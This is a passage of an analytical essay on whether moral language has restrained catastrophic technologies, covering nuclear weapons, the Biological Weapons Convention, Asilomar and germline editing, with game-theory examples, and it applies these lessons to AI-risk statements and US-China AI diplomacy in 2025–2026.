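Leaving room for local meanings can also be good in itself. The Eubios Ethics Institute document says that building local values into AI may increase public trust. For Thailand, its example, the values listed include Buddhist principles but also respect for the monarchy and avoiding politically sensitive topics. A Thai Buddhist and a Thai democrat might feel very differently about that list, and the participants admit that such cultural engineering can serve harmful political aims.

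People can also use the same vague word to support very different causes. Moreno recalls that in the 1980s and 1990s, AIDS activists appealed to personal autonomy to get a voice in how researchers ran drug trials. Today other people use the same principle to oppose vaccination. They didn't have to redefine autonomy, because its meaning had never included a limit on how far one person's choice may endanger others.

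Vague principles cause a further problem when an AI system has to apply them. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) criticise giving AI systems values as plain text, as developers do when they write constitutions. They say that vague principles fail in new situations, so developers have to keep patching them, and that political slogans can take them over. One of their examples is an AI moderator that bans members of a minority for reclaiming a slur. They want to record values together with the reasons behind them, for instance that honesty matters because it makes trust possible. They admit that this work is still mostly theoretical.

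If they are right, leaving out the reasons for a rule, which let Maritain's colleagues agree, creates a problem for AI. A system that doesn't know why a rule exists will have trouble applying it to a case that nobody imagined when writing it. Developers could supply the reasons themselves, but then they would be choosing between the traditions.

Treaty drafters partly have to choose between more signatures and more precision. Perhaps 190 governments would sign a treaty that said "keep AI under meaningful human control", but only 15 would sign one that said "an inspector from outside the company must see the system shut down successfully in 300 realistic tests". A company can't easily claim to have passed those tests if it hasn't. If the tests are independent, 300 successes are also good evidence that shutdown would fail less than 1% of the time under the same conditions.

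But most of those 190 governments have no company that could build such a system, so their promises rule out very little. The precise version would be worth more if the 15 included the countries with the leading developers. The other governments still matter, because their people would also die in a catastrophe, and their support would make it harder to dismiss the rule as a deal between rich countries. Every government could sign the general aim while the countries with leading developers negotiate the tests. Governments should probably negotiate both at the same time, because one that has already won praise for the general promise has less reason to accept the inspector.

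## What moral language did about earlier catastrophic technologies

Governments and scientists have promised before to hold back dangerous technologies, such as nuclear weapons, biological weapons and gene editing, and they usually made those promises partly in moral terms. Such promises matter only if they change what people do, and we can now look at what governments and scientists did after making them.

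Moral language could change conduct in at least three ways. It can help parties coordinate by making clear what each intends and what would count as defecting. It can stigmatise an act, so that anyone who commits it loses allies or self-respect. It can also give a leader who wants to hold back a reason she can state publicly when her real one, such as her generals' belief that the weapon is useless, would embarrass her. How much effect it has depends on what the parties stand to gain by ignoring it.

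### A game for two governments

Suppose governments A and B each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to race to build a new weapon or hold back. The payoffs are invented, and A's is listed first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let p be the probability that B restrains. On average, A can expect

- 4p if it restrains
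- 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2 if it races.

Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ p + 2, or p ≥ 2/3. Neither government wants to exploit the other in this game. Each races only because it fears that the other will, so assurance can be enough to prevent a race. If a joint declaration raises A's estimate of p from 60% to 70%, A should stop racing, even without a threat.

In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out a problem with promises in games of this kind. A government that had already decided to race would sign the declaration too, because it gets 3 instead of 2 if it can persuade the other government to restrain itself. A promise is therefore more convincing when it comes with a step that a government planning to cheat would want to avoid, such as dismantling a factory or letting inspectors in.

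If the lone racer's payoff rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p) = 3p + 2, which is more than 4p whatever p is. Even if A is certain that B will restrain itself, A gets 5 by racing and only 4 by keeping its word. Assurance is therefore useless, and both governments end up with 2 when they could have had 4. They need enforcement. For example, if inspectors catch half of all lone racers and the penalty is 4, the average penalty is 2, which brings the lone racer's payoff back to 3 and restores the first game.

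Stigma could replace inspections if disgrace harmed the racer by more than 1 on this scale. But governments that expect to keep a programme secret may not expect any disgrace.

### Doctors against nuclear war

In 1980 two cardiologists, the American Bernard Lown and the Russian Yevgeny Chazov, helped found International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW). Potter had called for an ethic of survival ten years earlier, but the doctors' argument was more clinical. A nuclear attack on a city would leave huge numbers of people with burns and hardly any hospitals or doctors to treat them. They reasoned that since doctors couldn't treat the victims, their duty to patients had to include preventing the war. American and Soviet members made this argument on Soviet television in 1982, and the organisation won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985.

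Kellis writes that its advocacy helped to halt the Cold War arms race. The dates are consistent with this claim. In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests, as Lown had urged, and in December 1987 he and Ronald Reagan signed a treaty to destroy a whole class of missiles.

But there are many other explanations. Gorbachev had just come to power in a country that could barely afford the arms race, Reagan himself was horrified by nuclear weapons, and millions of people who weren't doctors had marched against them. The doctors had already been making their case for five years while the world's stockpile kept growing.

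Their clearest contribution was probably to give Gorbachev a reason for disarming that he could use in public. He wrote that no serious politician had the right to disregard their conclusions. This is good evidence that he found them useful, but a leader who had already decided to disarm for economic reasons would also have been glad to quote them.

The appeal worked less well as a way of coordinating. The United States kept testing, and the Soviets resumed after pausing alone for about eighteen months. Some Western critics had never trusted the Soviet doctors to speak independently, especially since Chazov had signed a letter denouncing the dissident Andrei Sakharov. The 1987 treaty, which allowed each side to inspect the other's bases, worked better.

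Later research gives the doctors' method some support. War Prevention Initiative summarises two survey experiments in which vivid information about what a nuclear strike does to a city made people less likely to support one. But people were more willing to support a strike if the president had chosen it than if the choice was their own, so even a frightened public may support a leader who is determined to strike.

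IPPNW later launched a campaign that led to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. The treaty's supporters hoped it would stigmatise nuclear weapons as earlier treaties had stigmatised landmines, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Altered Nuclear Order in the Wake of the Russia-Ukraine War* argues that leaders of many threatened countries have learned from the invasion of Ukraine to rely more on nuclear deterrence. Finland and Sweden, for instance, gave up their long-standing neutrality and applied to join NATO, a nuclear alliance.

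### A treaty without inspectors

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germs as weapons. Its preamble says using such weapons would be "repugnant to the conscience of mankind".

The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969 and destroyed its stocks. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly built the largest germ weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff, much of it under a supposedly civilian agency called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia admitted to the programme in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

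The American and Soviet governments accepted the same moral language about germ weapons and did opposite things, so the language can't explain much by itself. American officials doubted that germs were much use in battle, had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and didn't want to encourage a cheap means of mass killing that poorer countries could copy. Restraint therefore served American interests whatever the Soviets did. Moral language still let President Nixon present the decision as a service to humanity, which was more appealing than saying that the weapons weren't worth the money.

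The Soviet military seems to have thought it was playing the second game, in which a side that races alone wins. The convention had no inspectors who might have changed that view. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later moved to the United States, said he had believed that the Americans were cheating too. If his colleagues agreed, the treaty had failed even to assure them that the other side was complying.

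Stigma had some effect, because the Soviets went to great trouble to hide their biological weapons programme. A government that denies having a weapon can't easily threaten anyone with it. But the secrecy also made the programme harder to stop, and the people of Sverdlovsk got worse medical care because officials lied about what was killing them. When governments agreed a treaty on chemical weapons twenty years after the one on biological weapons, they included inspections.

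### Asilomar

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked biologists worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. By most accounts biologists everywhere complied, even though some gave up a lead over their rivals.

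The following February, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California, along with a few lawyers and some journalists. The scientists agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that increased with the estimated risk. For riskier experiments, they wanted sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the lab. They still ruled out a few experiments, such as those with highly dangerous germs.

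Asilomar encourages people who believe in voluntary restraint, but it had unusual advantages. There were few laboratories, most of the leading scientists knew one another, and the moratorium lasted only about seven months. The participants also had selfish reasons to agree. Lawyers at the meeting warned them that an accident could lead to expensive lawsuits, and many feared that politicians would impose stricter rules if they did nothing.

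The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) soon made the recommendations enforceable, turning them into conditions for its grants in 1976. Martin Cline of the University of California lost some of his NIH funding after he tried recombinant gene therapy on two patients abroad without approval in 1980. NIH had no such power over the Soviet germ weapons programme, which was trying to use the same techniques to make bacteria resist antibiotics.

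Moral language was also only a small part of the agreement. Everyone already accepted that scientists shouldn't start epidemics. They needed to specify what that duty required in practice, and they did so at the meeting by setting out what kind of laboratory each experiment required. The organisers had deliberately left biological warfare and changes to human genes off the agenda, which made agreement easier. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium.

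### A consensus that nobody could find

Forty years later, scientists faced the question of whether to edit the human germline, one of the questions that Asilomar had left out. Germline editing changes the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos, so the resulting children can pass the changes on. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to go ahead until the safety problems were resolved and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application".

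Unlike the Asilomar rules, this condition gave scientists no way to check whether they had met it. Center for Genetics and Society's *How Can We Assess Public Opinion?* argues that only a robust process of public deliberation could show that a consensus existed, and that scientists and bioethicists had mostly held their discussions without the civil society groups concerned with equity and justice. People disagreed at the time. Baylis (2017), in *Human germline genome editing and broad societal consensus*, contrasted some scientists' caution with a patient advocate's view that anyone able to fix these diseases should simply do it.

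In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. According to Françoise Baylis's essay *Human Genome Editing*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the condemnation was swift and nearly unanimous, and many critics said he had ignored an international consensus. Baylis, who had long wanted such a consensus, wondered which one they meant. There was no consensus about editing embryos, but there was an agreement, mostly among experts, to wait for one, and He Jiankui had broken it.

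That same week, He Jiankui and his colleagues published ethical principles for this kind of work, including mercy for families in need and respect for the child's autonomy. The journal later retracted the article. The principles sounded much like anyone else's, and they didn't stop him from editing embryos to prevent HIV infection, which parents with HIV can already avoid passing on by safer methods.

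The 2015 statement also didn't make other people act in time. Several American scientists knew something of He Jiankui's plans, and some advised him against them, but none alerted the public. The stigma took effect only after the twins were born. He lost his university post, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China later made it a crime to implant edited human embryos. The outcry surely encouraged the authorities to act, though they also had their country's scientific reputation to protect.

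In March 2019 a group that included Baylis and Paul Berg called for a global moratorium on clinical uses of human germline editing. The Hastings Center's *Pursue Public Engagement, but Don't Expect 'Broad Societal Consensus'* reports that the group wanted any country that allowed an application to first establish a broad consensus "in the nation". The essay casts doubt on whether even this is achievable, since people disagree about human life from conception onwards. If that's right, the condition is in effect a permanent ban, and some people may support it for that reason.

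*Polarizing biotechnologies and a polarized public* (Feeney, 2025) gives a different reason for doubt. People increasingly judge a claim by who makes it, so giving them better information won't produce agreement if they distrust whoever provides it. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Heritable human genome editing* observes that earlier reports on heritable genome editing all emphasise public engagement, but Feeney finds that none of the major reports anticipated this polarisation. Simple forms of engagement may make it worse. Careful deliberation, in which people give reasons and listen to each other, has sometimes reduced hostility in deeply divided societies such as Northern Ireland. But it is slow, expensive and small-scale, and Northern Ireland had leaders on both sides who wanted it to work.

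In an abstract for the Center for the Study of Bioethics, Feeney also asks whether editing should require a broad consensus at all, or only engagement with those directly or substantially at risk. The narrower requirement could be sensible for a treatment that affects a few families. But when a technology could cause a global catastrophe, everyone is directly at risk, so even the narrower requirement would mean engaging everyone.

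### Is there a nuclear taboo?

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued in 1999, and again in a 2007 book, that deterrence can't fully explain this. The United States didn't use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, for instance, although the Vietcong had none to retaliate with. She thinks a taboo had developed, so that leaders came to see nuclear weapons as something a decent country doesn't use.

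A taboo in this sense is stronger than an ordinary norm. People who obey a norm may still weigh the advantages of breaking it, whereas people under a taboo don't seriously consider breaking it. Schwartz (2024) explains that a taboo could restrain leaders through their own consciences, voters at home or opinion abroad. He cites the historian Matthew Jones, who found that American officials feared a second nuclear attack on an Asian population would make their country look racist. The officials lacked a reason for the attack that they could state publicly, whereas the doctors had given Gorbachev a reason he could state publicly.

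There are rival explanations here too. Jungles contain few good targets for a nuclear bomb, the Vietcong had nuclear-armed allies, and leaders may have worried about setting a precedent. But American attitudes to the atomic bombings of Japan have changed in the direction Tannenwald would expect. War on the Rocks reports that just after the war, 53.5% of Americans supported dropping both bombs, and another 22.7% wished the president had quickly used many more. By 2015 those shares had fallen to 28.5% and 2.9%.

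Regretting an old attack is different from refusing a new one. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tested the nuclear taboo by asking Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on an imaginary site in Syria where terrorists were building a nuclear bomb. The study varied how likely each strike was to destroy the site.

| Chance of success | Preferred the nuclear strike |
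|---|---|
| Nuclear 90%, conventional 90% | About 19% |
| Nuclear 90%, conventional 70% | About 39% |
| Nuclear 90%, conventional 45% | About 51% |

Most people preferred a conventional strike when it worked equally well, so they had some aversion to nuclear weapons, but a military advantage overcame it for many of them. If they had considered nuclear weapons unthinkable, support for using them would have stayed low in every row. Those who objected seemed mainly to fear setting a precedent that other countries might follow against America or its allies.

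A second experiment, in Sagan and Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, described a war in which a nuclear attack on an Iranian city would spare American troops a deadly invasion. According to *Atomic responsiveness* (Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, 2025), more than half of the Americans preferred the nuclear attack and almost 60% would have approved of it. A later study of Britain, France and Israel found broadly similar attitudes. Schwartz then ran three experiments in the United States and one in India, changing only which country carried out the strike. People approved of an ally's nuclear attack about as readily as their own government's, and saw it as no less moral. They judged nuclear attacks by non-allied countries more harshly, but they judged those countries' conventional attacks more harshly too.

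Schwartz's explanation is a reason not to rely too heavily on moral language. People often support violence because they think morality demands it, and protecting one's own side is a moral reason. So people may use moral language to justify a nuclear attack, and appeals to "non-maleficence" have to compete with appeals to "loyalty", which appears in more of the world's moral codes.

Other surveys seem to offer stronger evidence for the taboo. Majorities in the United States and South Korea opposed using nuclear weapons first against Russia or North Korea. In another survey Schwartz cites, Russians were more likely to disapprove of a nuclear attack than a conventional one in an imaginary war with NATO in the Baltics. But Russia, North Korea and NATO could all strike back, so people would give the same answers out of fear as out of morality. Ukraine is a harder test of the taboo because it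 has no nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *What the Russian Public Thinks About the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has argued that the Russian government won't break the taboo for fear of losing broad support at home. He may be right, but even Russians who oppose a nuclear strike on Ukraine could be thinking of NATO's response rather than morality.

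The war in Ukraine seems to have affected opinion on using nuclear weapons unevenly. Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too* finds that Russian attitudes to using them against NATO stayed stable after the invasion. *Hawks in the making?* surveyed the same Europeans in September 2020 and June 2022 and found them more willing to use nuclear weapons in the second survey.

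Defenders of the taboo have two good replies to the experiments. The first is that imaginary crises are a poor guide to real ones. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) argue in *The Trump Taboo Test* that such scenarios lack real political stakes and context. The second is that the public doesn't decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Smetana and colleagues cite earlier research in which political elites were strongly averse to nuclear strikes even when they offered major military advantages.

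But public opinion can sway elites. In an experiment, Smetana and colleagues asked British members of parliament and British and American officials to imagine advising their leader after an Iranian chemical attack had killed at least 4,700 of their troops. Those who read that 81% of the public would support a nuclear response were more willing to endorse one than those who read that support was low. In another scenario, in which North Korea had already used a nuclear weapon, public opinion had a clear effect only on the British officials. Voters can therefore restrain or encourage a leader, and they seem to matter most when nobody has yet broken the nuclear taboo.

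Moral argument can change voters' views, at least briefly. In one study that Smetana and colleagues describe, reminding people of ethical and legal norms against targeting civilians reduced support for bombing an Iranian city. But a leader who wanted the attack would be arguing for it at the same time. In *The Nuclear Taboo Is a Myth*, Schwartz calls for stronger checks on governments instead of relying on persuasion.

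The nuclear taboo may have faced its most serious recent test in late 2022, when the US administration believed that Russia was close to using a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. That November the leaders of the G20, a group that includes Russia, declared that "the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons is inadmissible". Russia didn't use a nuclear weapon, but the US had also privately warned Moscow of catastrophic consequences, so it's impossible to tell how much the declaration contributed. The declaration didn't end the threats. Seitz (2026), in *Nuclear Deterrence Needs to Account for Domestic Politics*, notes that media accounts suggest nuclear bluster is more common than ever.

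## Moral language in the attempts to coordinate on AI

Governments had been building nuclear weapons for nearly forty years when doctors argued against them on Soviet television. People who fear an AI catastrophe have spoken up earlier in the technology's development, and some of their statements are about systems that nobody has built yet. Their demands have become more specific since 2017, and some signers of the early statements have not signed the later ones.

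### What the signatories asked for

The 2017 Asilomar AI Principles use "should" in 19 of the 23 principles and "must" in only three. Two of those three are about catastrophe. One requires planning for catastrophic risks, and the other requires strict control of systems that improve or copy themselves. The third is about personal liberty. The Principles don't specify who must do the planning. They are clearer about racing, where they say that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety.

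Elon Musk endorsed these principles. In March 2023 he also signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause and registered his own AI company, xAI. As Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) note in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, "there was no pause". Musk may have been sincere, since someone can want everybody to stop without wanting to stop alone. But his rivals couldn't have told from his signature what he was about to do.

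In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, published a 22-word statement. The signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", like pandemics and nuclear war. They included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as Chinese scientists such as Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng Yi. The statement doesn't require anyone to stop doing anything, so a company could sign it and carry on building AI. Druzin and colleagues record that Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, repeated the statement at the UN General Assembly four months later. This is fair evidence that shared wording can put a subject on the agenda, though Dowden's government didn't have to change any policy to use it.

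Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Chinese and Western scientists, proposed five red lines at their Beijing meeting in March 2024. One is that no AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses. This line concerns ability, so a model that could carry out such attacks crosses it even if it always refuses to. GPT-6 Astra probably crossed it in 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that the model was Critical for computer attacks. Outsiders could compare the line with the evidence, but OpenAI had never agreed to it, and nobody had settled what should happen after a system crossed it. Another of the five lines forbids systems from "unduly" increasing their own power, so somebody would have to decide how much of an increase is acceptable.

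In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations called for red lines for AI. They left governments to choose the lines but wanted an agreement with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. As that deadline approached, the closest thing to such an agreement was an unwritten understanding between two presidents about military AI.

A month later, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until two conditions hold. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whom the ban would bind most directly, had all signed the 2023 statement but did not sign this one, which made a more definite demand.

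| Text | Main demand | Who must act | Could outsiders tell if nobody complied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles (2017) | Don't cut corners on safety; plan for catastrophic risks | AI teams, or nobody in particular | Rarely |
| Extinction statement (2023) | Make the risk of extinction a global priority | Nobody in particular | Hardly |
| Beijing red lines (2024) | Keep certain dangerous abilities out of AI systems | Developers and governments | For some of the lines |
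| Call for red lines (2025) | Agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026 | Governments | Yes |
| Superintelligence statement (2025) | Don't build superintelligence until two conditions hold | In practice, governments | Partly |

In 2026 the gentler verb "pace" became popular. A July letter was titled "Pacing the Frontier", and in September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". Pacing implies that development continues. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Amodei thought that stricter regulation would require cooperation with China, but also that China must not become the dominant AI power. A Chinese official might reasonably ask whether China was expected to slow down alongside the United States or to remain behind it.

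Religious leaders have joined in too. On 30 October 2026 the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body, held a meeting with the Future of Life Institute. Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican's 'strong moral leadership' on AI* reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell called for systems that are "guaranteed to remain under control". The academy's president said that scientists and the Church share the question of how to keep AI serving people and the common good. Agreeing on that question is much easier than agreeing on Russell's answer, because no developer can currently give such a guarantee.

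### Two conditions, ten years apart

The superintelligence statement has two conditions: a broad scientific consensus that people will develop the technology safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". These closely resemble the two conditions that the organisers of the 2015 germline summit set.

The scientific conditions differ in that the 2015 organisers wanted the safety problems solved, whereas the 2025 signatories want scientists to agree that superintelligence will be safe. A survey could establish whether scientists agree, but they might agree and be wrong. The result would also depend on whom the survey included and how much agreement counted as consensus. If one researcher in ten will never believe that anyone can control a superintelligence, defining consensus as 95% agreement makes the ban permanent. If the survey includes only the companies' staff, the ban may end soon.

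In an abstract for the Center for the Study of Bioethics, Adam Ford proposes something closer to the stopping rules of a clinical trial. Governments would ban irreversible steps until developers had met evidence thresholds written down beforehand. That avoids the argument about who counts as a scientist, but someone still has to decide what evidence would be enough, and ruling out a rare catastrophe takes a very large number of realistic tests.

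"Buy-in" is a lower standard than "consensus", since 70% support could be strong buy-in even if the other 30% were strongly opposed. Superhuman AI doesn't yet have public buy-in in the United States. In the Future of Life Institute's own poll of 2,000 American adults, 64% thought nobody should develop it until it is proven safe, or ever, and only 5% wanted fast, unregulated development. But the signatories didn't specify whose buy-in counts, and Americans can't give it on behalf of people in India or China.

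Germline editing also allows people to decide case by case. A country could permit editing to prevent a fatal childhood disease and forbid it for height. It would be much harder to approve superintelligence only for curing cancer.

The history of the germline conditions suggests that public buy-in will be the first of the new conditions to weaken. In 2020 an international commission of scientific academies set out detailed technical requirements for the first uses of germline editing. The summit had wanted a broad consensus, but the commission asked only for extensive public dialogue before a country decides. Mario Ruiz Serrano objects, in another abstract for the same conference, that the democratic mechanisms the commission relied on don't guarantee citizens any real control. The commissioners had a practical reason for the change, since people can confirm that a dialogue took place but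 can't tell when a consensus has been reached. For the same reason, "strong public buy-in" could easily become a requirement only to hold public meetings.

### One dialogue with two names

While the signatories were asking governments to act, the United States and China had begun to discuss AI. Trump and Xi Jinping talked about it at a summit in May 2026, and the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned talks as the first on AI between the two countries under the Trump administration. At first, leaders on both sides treated the moral language of AI warnings as a trick to help the other country. Trump called existential fears a "sick conspiracy" to help China, and Chinese leaders and state-backed media accused Amodei of fearmongering to help America.

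They agreed on a dialogue anyway, during Xi's visit to Washington in late September. The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both governments promised to exchange views on risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting incidents.

The two governments then gave different accounts of the name. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed on "super intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording". This response politely avoided adopting the term, and Chinese officials continued to say "AI".

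Calling AI "superintelligence" does little harm for now, because both names refer to the same technology. But "superintelligence" already had a narrower meaning. To the people who signed the 2025 statement, it means a future system that can outperform humans at nearly everything. Trump's usage also includes the program that suggests the next word in a text message. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* uses "SI" for ordinary AI and then quotes a member of Congress who wants to "ban artificial superintelligence". A reader who knows only the new meaning might think she wants to ban existing chatbots. If negotiators ever draft a treaty on superintelligence, they will need to define the term at the start.

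The announcements also left some doubt about dates. The White House promised the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese government promised it "in" November. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, China's commerce ministry said that Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already held the first session. But Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* described the November talks as the first. This confusion did no harm, but officials who have to warn each other about a runaway AI agent will need to be more exact.

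### A promise that binds only morally

On 29 September, a few days after Xi left, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The companies promised internal controls and an outside auditor. The accord is voluntary, but Trump called it morally binding.

A promise is usually made to someone who can complain if it is broken and can also release the promiser. If the companies made their promise to Trump, he can release them whenever he likes. If they made it to the public, no particular person can release them or hold them to it. The phrase still has some use, because it makes it harder for a company that dismisses its auditor to say it never promised anything.

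A little arithmetic shows how much a promise of this kind should reassure anyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that outsiders think there is a 60% chance that a company really intends to hold back. Signing costs almost nothing, so 95% of companies with that intention sign, and so do 90% of companies that plan to race. Once a company has signed, the chance that it intends to hold back is

(0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.9) ≈ 0.61

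The signature has raised the estimate by one percentage point. Now suppose that signing also means letting the auditor publish whatever it finds. Perhaps 80% of the restrained companies would still sign, but only 20% of the racers:

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 0.86

Both promises could use the same moral language, but the second is better evidence of restraint because those who intend to race don't want to sign it. In the earlier coordination game, a government needed to be only two-thirds sure that the other side would hold back before restraint made sense, so the second kind of promise could give enough assurance even if the first did not.

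### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent described an agreement about military AI, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him wording it in several ways. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement.

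These are different rules. Suppose a general orders an attack, and a swarm of drones then chooses its own targets. The last version allows this because a human launched the operation. The first forbids it unless a person takes part in choosing each target. Under the middle one, it depends on whether a single strike counts as major. "Involved" is also a weak word, since an officer who watches a screen while the machine decides is involved in some sense.

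The Chinese account was broader and vaguer. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", without limiting this to the military. VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement Bessent described. Yet the Russian state outlet Sputnik reports in *APEC Summit* (2026) that on the same day Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin issued a written joint declaration that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. That wording was already familiar to officials, because Reagan and Gorbachev had used almost the same sentence in 1985.

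Earlier, in November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the affirmation, so officials can quote it, though it covers only one kind of decision. The 2026 understanding covers far more decisions but has no agreed wording, so either side can later remember it differently.

On 20 November Trump also said he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, because the technology "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that no details followed about what the guardrails would be or how they would apply. Ten days earlier Bessent had said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China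 should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It isn't clear whether officials held the separate session they had promised for November, or whether the summit took its place.

### One Chinese word for safety and security

In the Global Times account, Xi told Trump that their countries should guard against the "safety risks" of AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua, China's state news agency, which used the phrase "security risks" for what seems to be the same remark. "Safety" and "security" are probably both translations of *anquan*, a Chinese word that covers both meanings.

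English speakers usually connect safety with accidents, such as a model deleting a hospital's records, and security with enemies, such as a spy who steals a model. The difference matters in negotiations because governments often share what they know about accidents, as they do with plane crashes, but hide their weaknesses from enemies.

Suppose a Chinese official proposes an exchange on AI *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security". If the interpreter says "safety", the official's American counterpart may expect a useful discussion of tests. If the interpreter says "security", the American may suspect that the official wants to learn where American models are easiest to attack.

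In 2024 a Chinese standards committee issued requirements for generative AI, which translators have called both "safety" and "security" requirements. The committee's list of risks begins with content that violates core socialist values. An American negotiator who agreed that each country should recognise the other's AI safety tests might unknowingly endorse a test for political conformity.

A single word with two meanings can also make agreement easier. Chinese officials can support an *anquan* dialogue without first deciding whether they worry more about accidents or foreign enemies. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. The Chinese title translates "safe" as *anquan* but "secure" as a word meaning "reliable". Delegates could therefore support slightly different lists without needing to notice the difference,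 because the resolution was not binding.

Still, this problem is easy to exaggerate. Professional interpreters know about it, and Chinese speakers can add a word to make clear which meaning they intend. The International Atomic Energy Agency already does this for nuclear power, using *anquan* for safety and a different word, *anbao*, for security. Having two words doesn't prevent confusion in English either. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and people argued about how much its work would change. (A plain Chinese translation of the two names could be identical.)

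Negotiators can avoid most of the difficulty by describing events instead of using either word. "Tell us within six hours if one of your AI systems attacks a computer network without authorisation" means much the same in both languages, although the two sides would still have to agree on who can authorise an attack.

### Everyone else

The Chinese government doesn't want a dialogue with Washington to be the only forum on AI. When a reporter asked whether such a dialogue was enough for governing AI worldwide, a foreign ministry spokesman said the UN should be "the main channel", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

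In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which every member state can take part. But it confined both to non-military uses. The Dialogue, where Mozambique has a seat, therefore does not cover the rule that Trump and Xi discussed in Shenzhen, although people in Mozambique would also suffer if an autonomous weapon started a nuclear war.

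### Whether states already have a duty to act

Perhaps governments don't need to make new promises, because existing law already requires them to act. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, who are law professors in Hong Kong, argue roughly as follows:

1. Under human rights law, states must take active steps to protect people's lives.
2. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, so states may not postpone protecting people from an irreversible harm just because the science is uncertain.
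3. AI might cause human extinction, which would be irreversible, and experts generally agree that the risk is not zero.
4. So states must regulate AI to reduce that risk.

The first step is fairly secure for states that have accepted the main treaty on civil and political rights. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it. The United States has ratified it but has long maintained that it owes duties under the treaty only to people on its own territory. The two governments whose conduct matters most can therefore plausibly deny that the argument applies to them, at least with respect to foreigners. A defender of the argument could answer that each government must still protect its own citizens, who would also die.

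The second step is more doubtful. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact content of the precautionary principle. In 2011 an international tribunal on the law of the sea described a trend towards making the principle part of customary law, which suggests that the process wasn't yet complete. Druzin and colleagues' argument also depends on the principle applying well beyond the environmental treaties where it developed.

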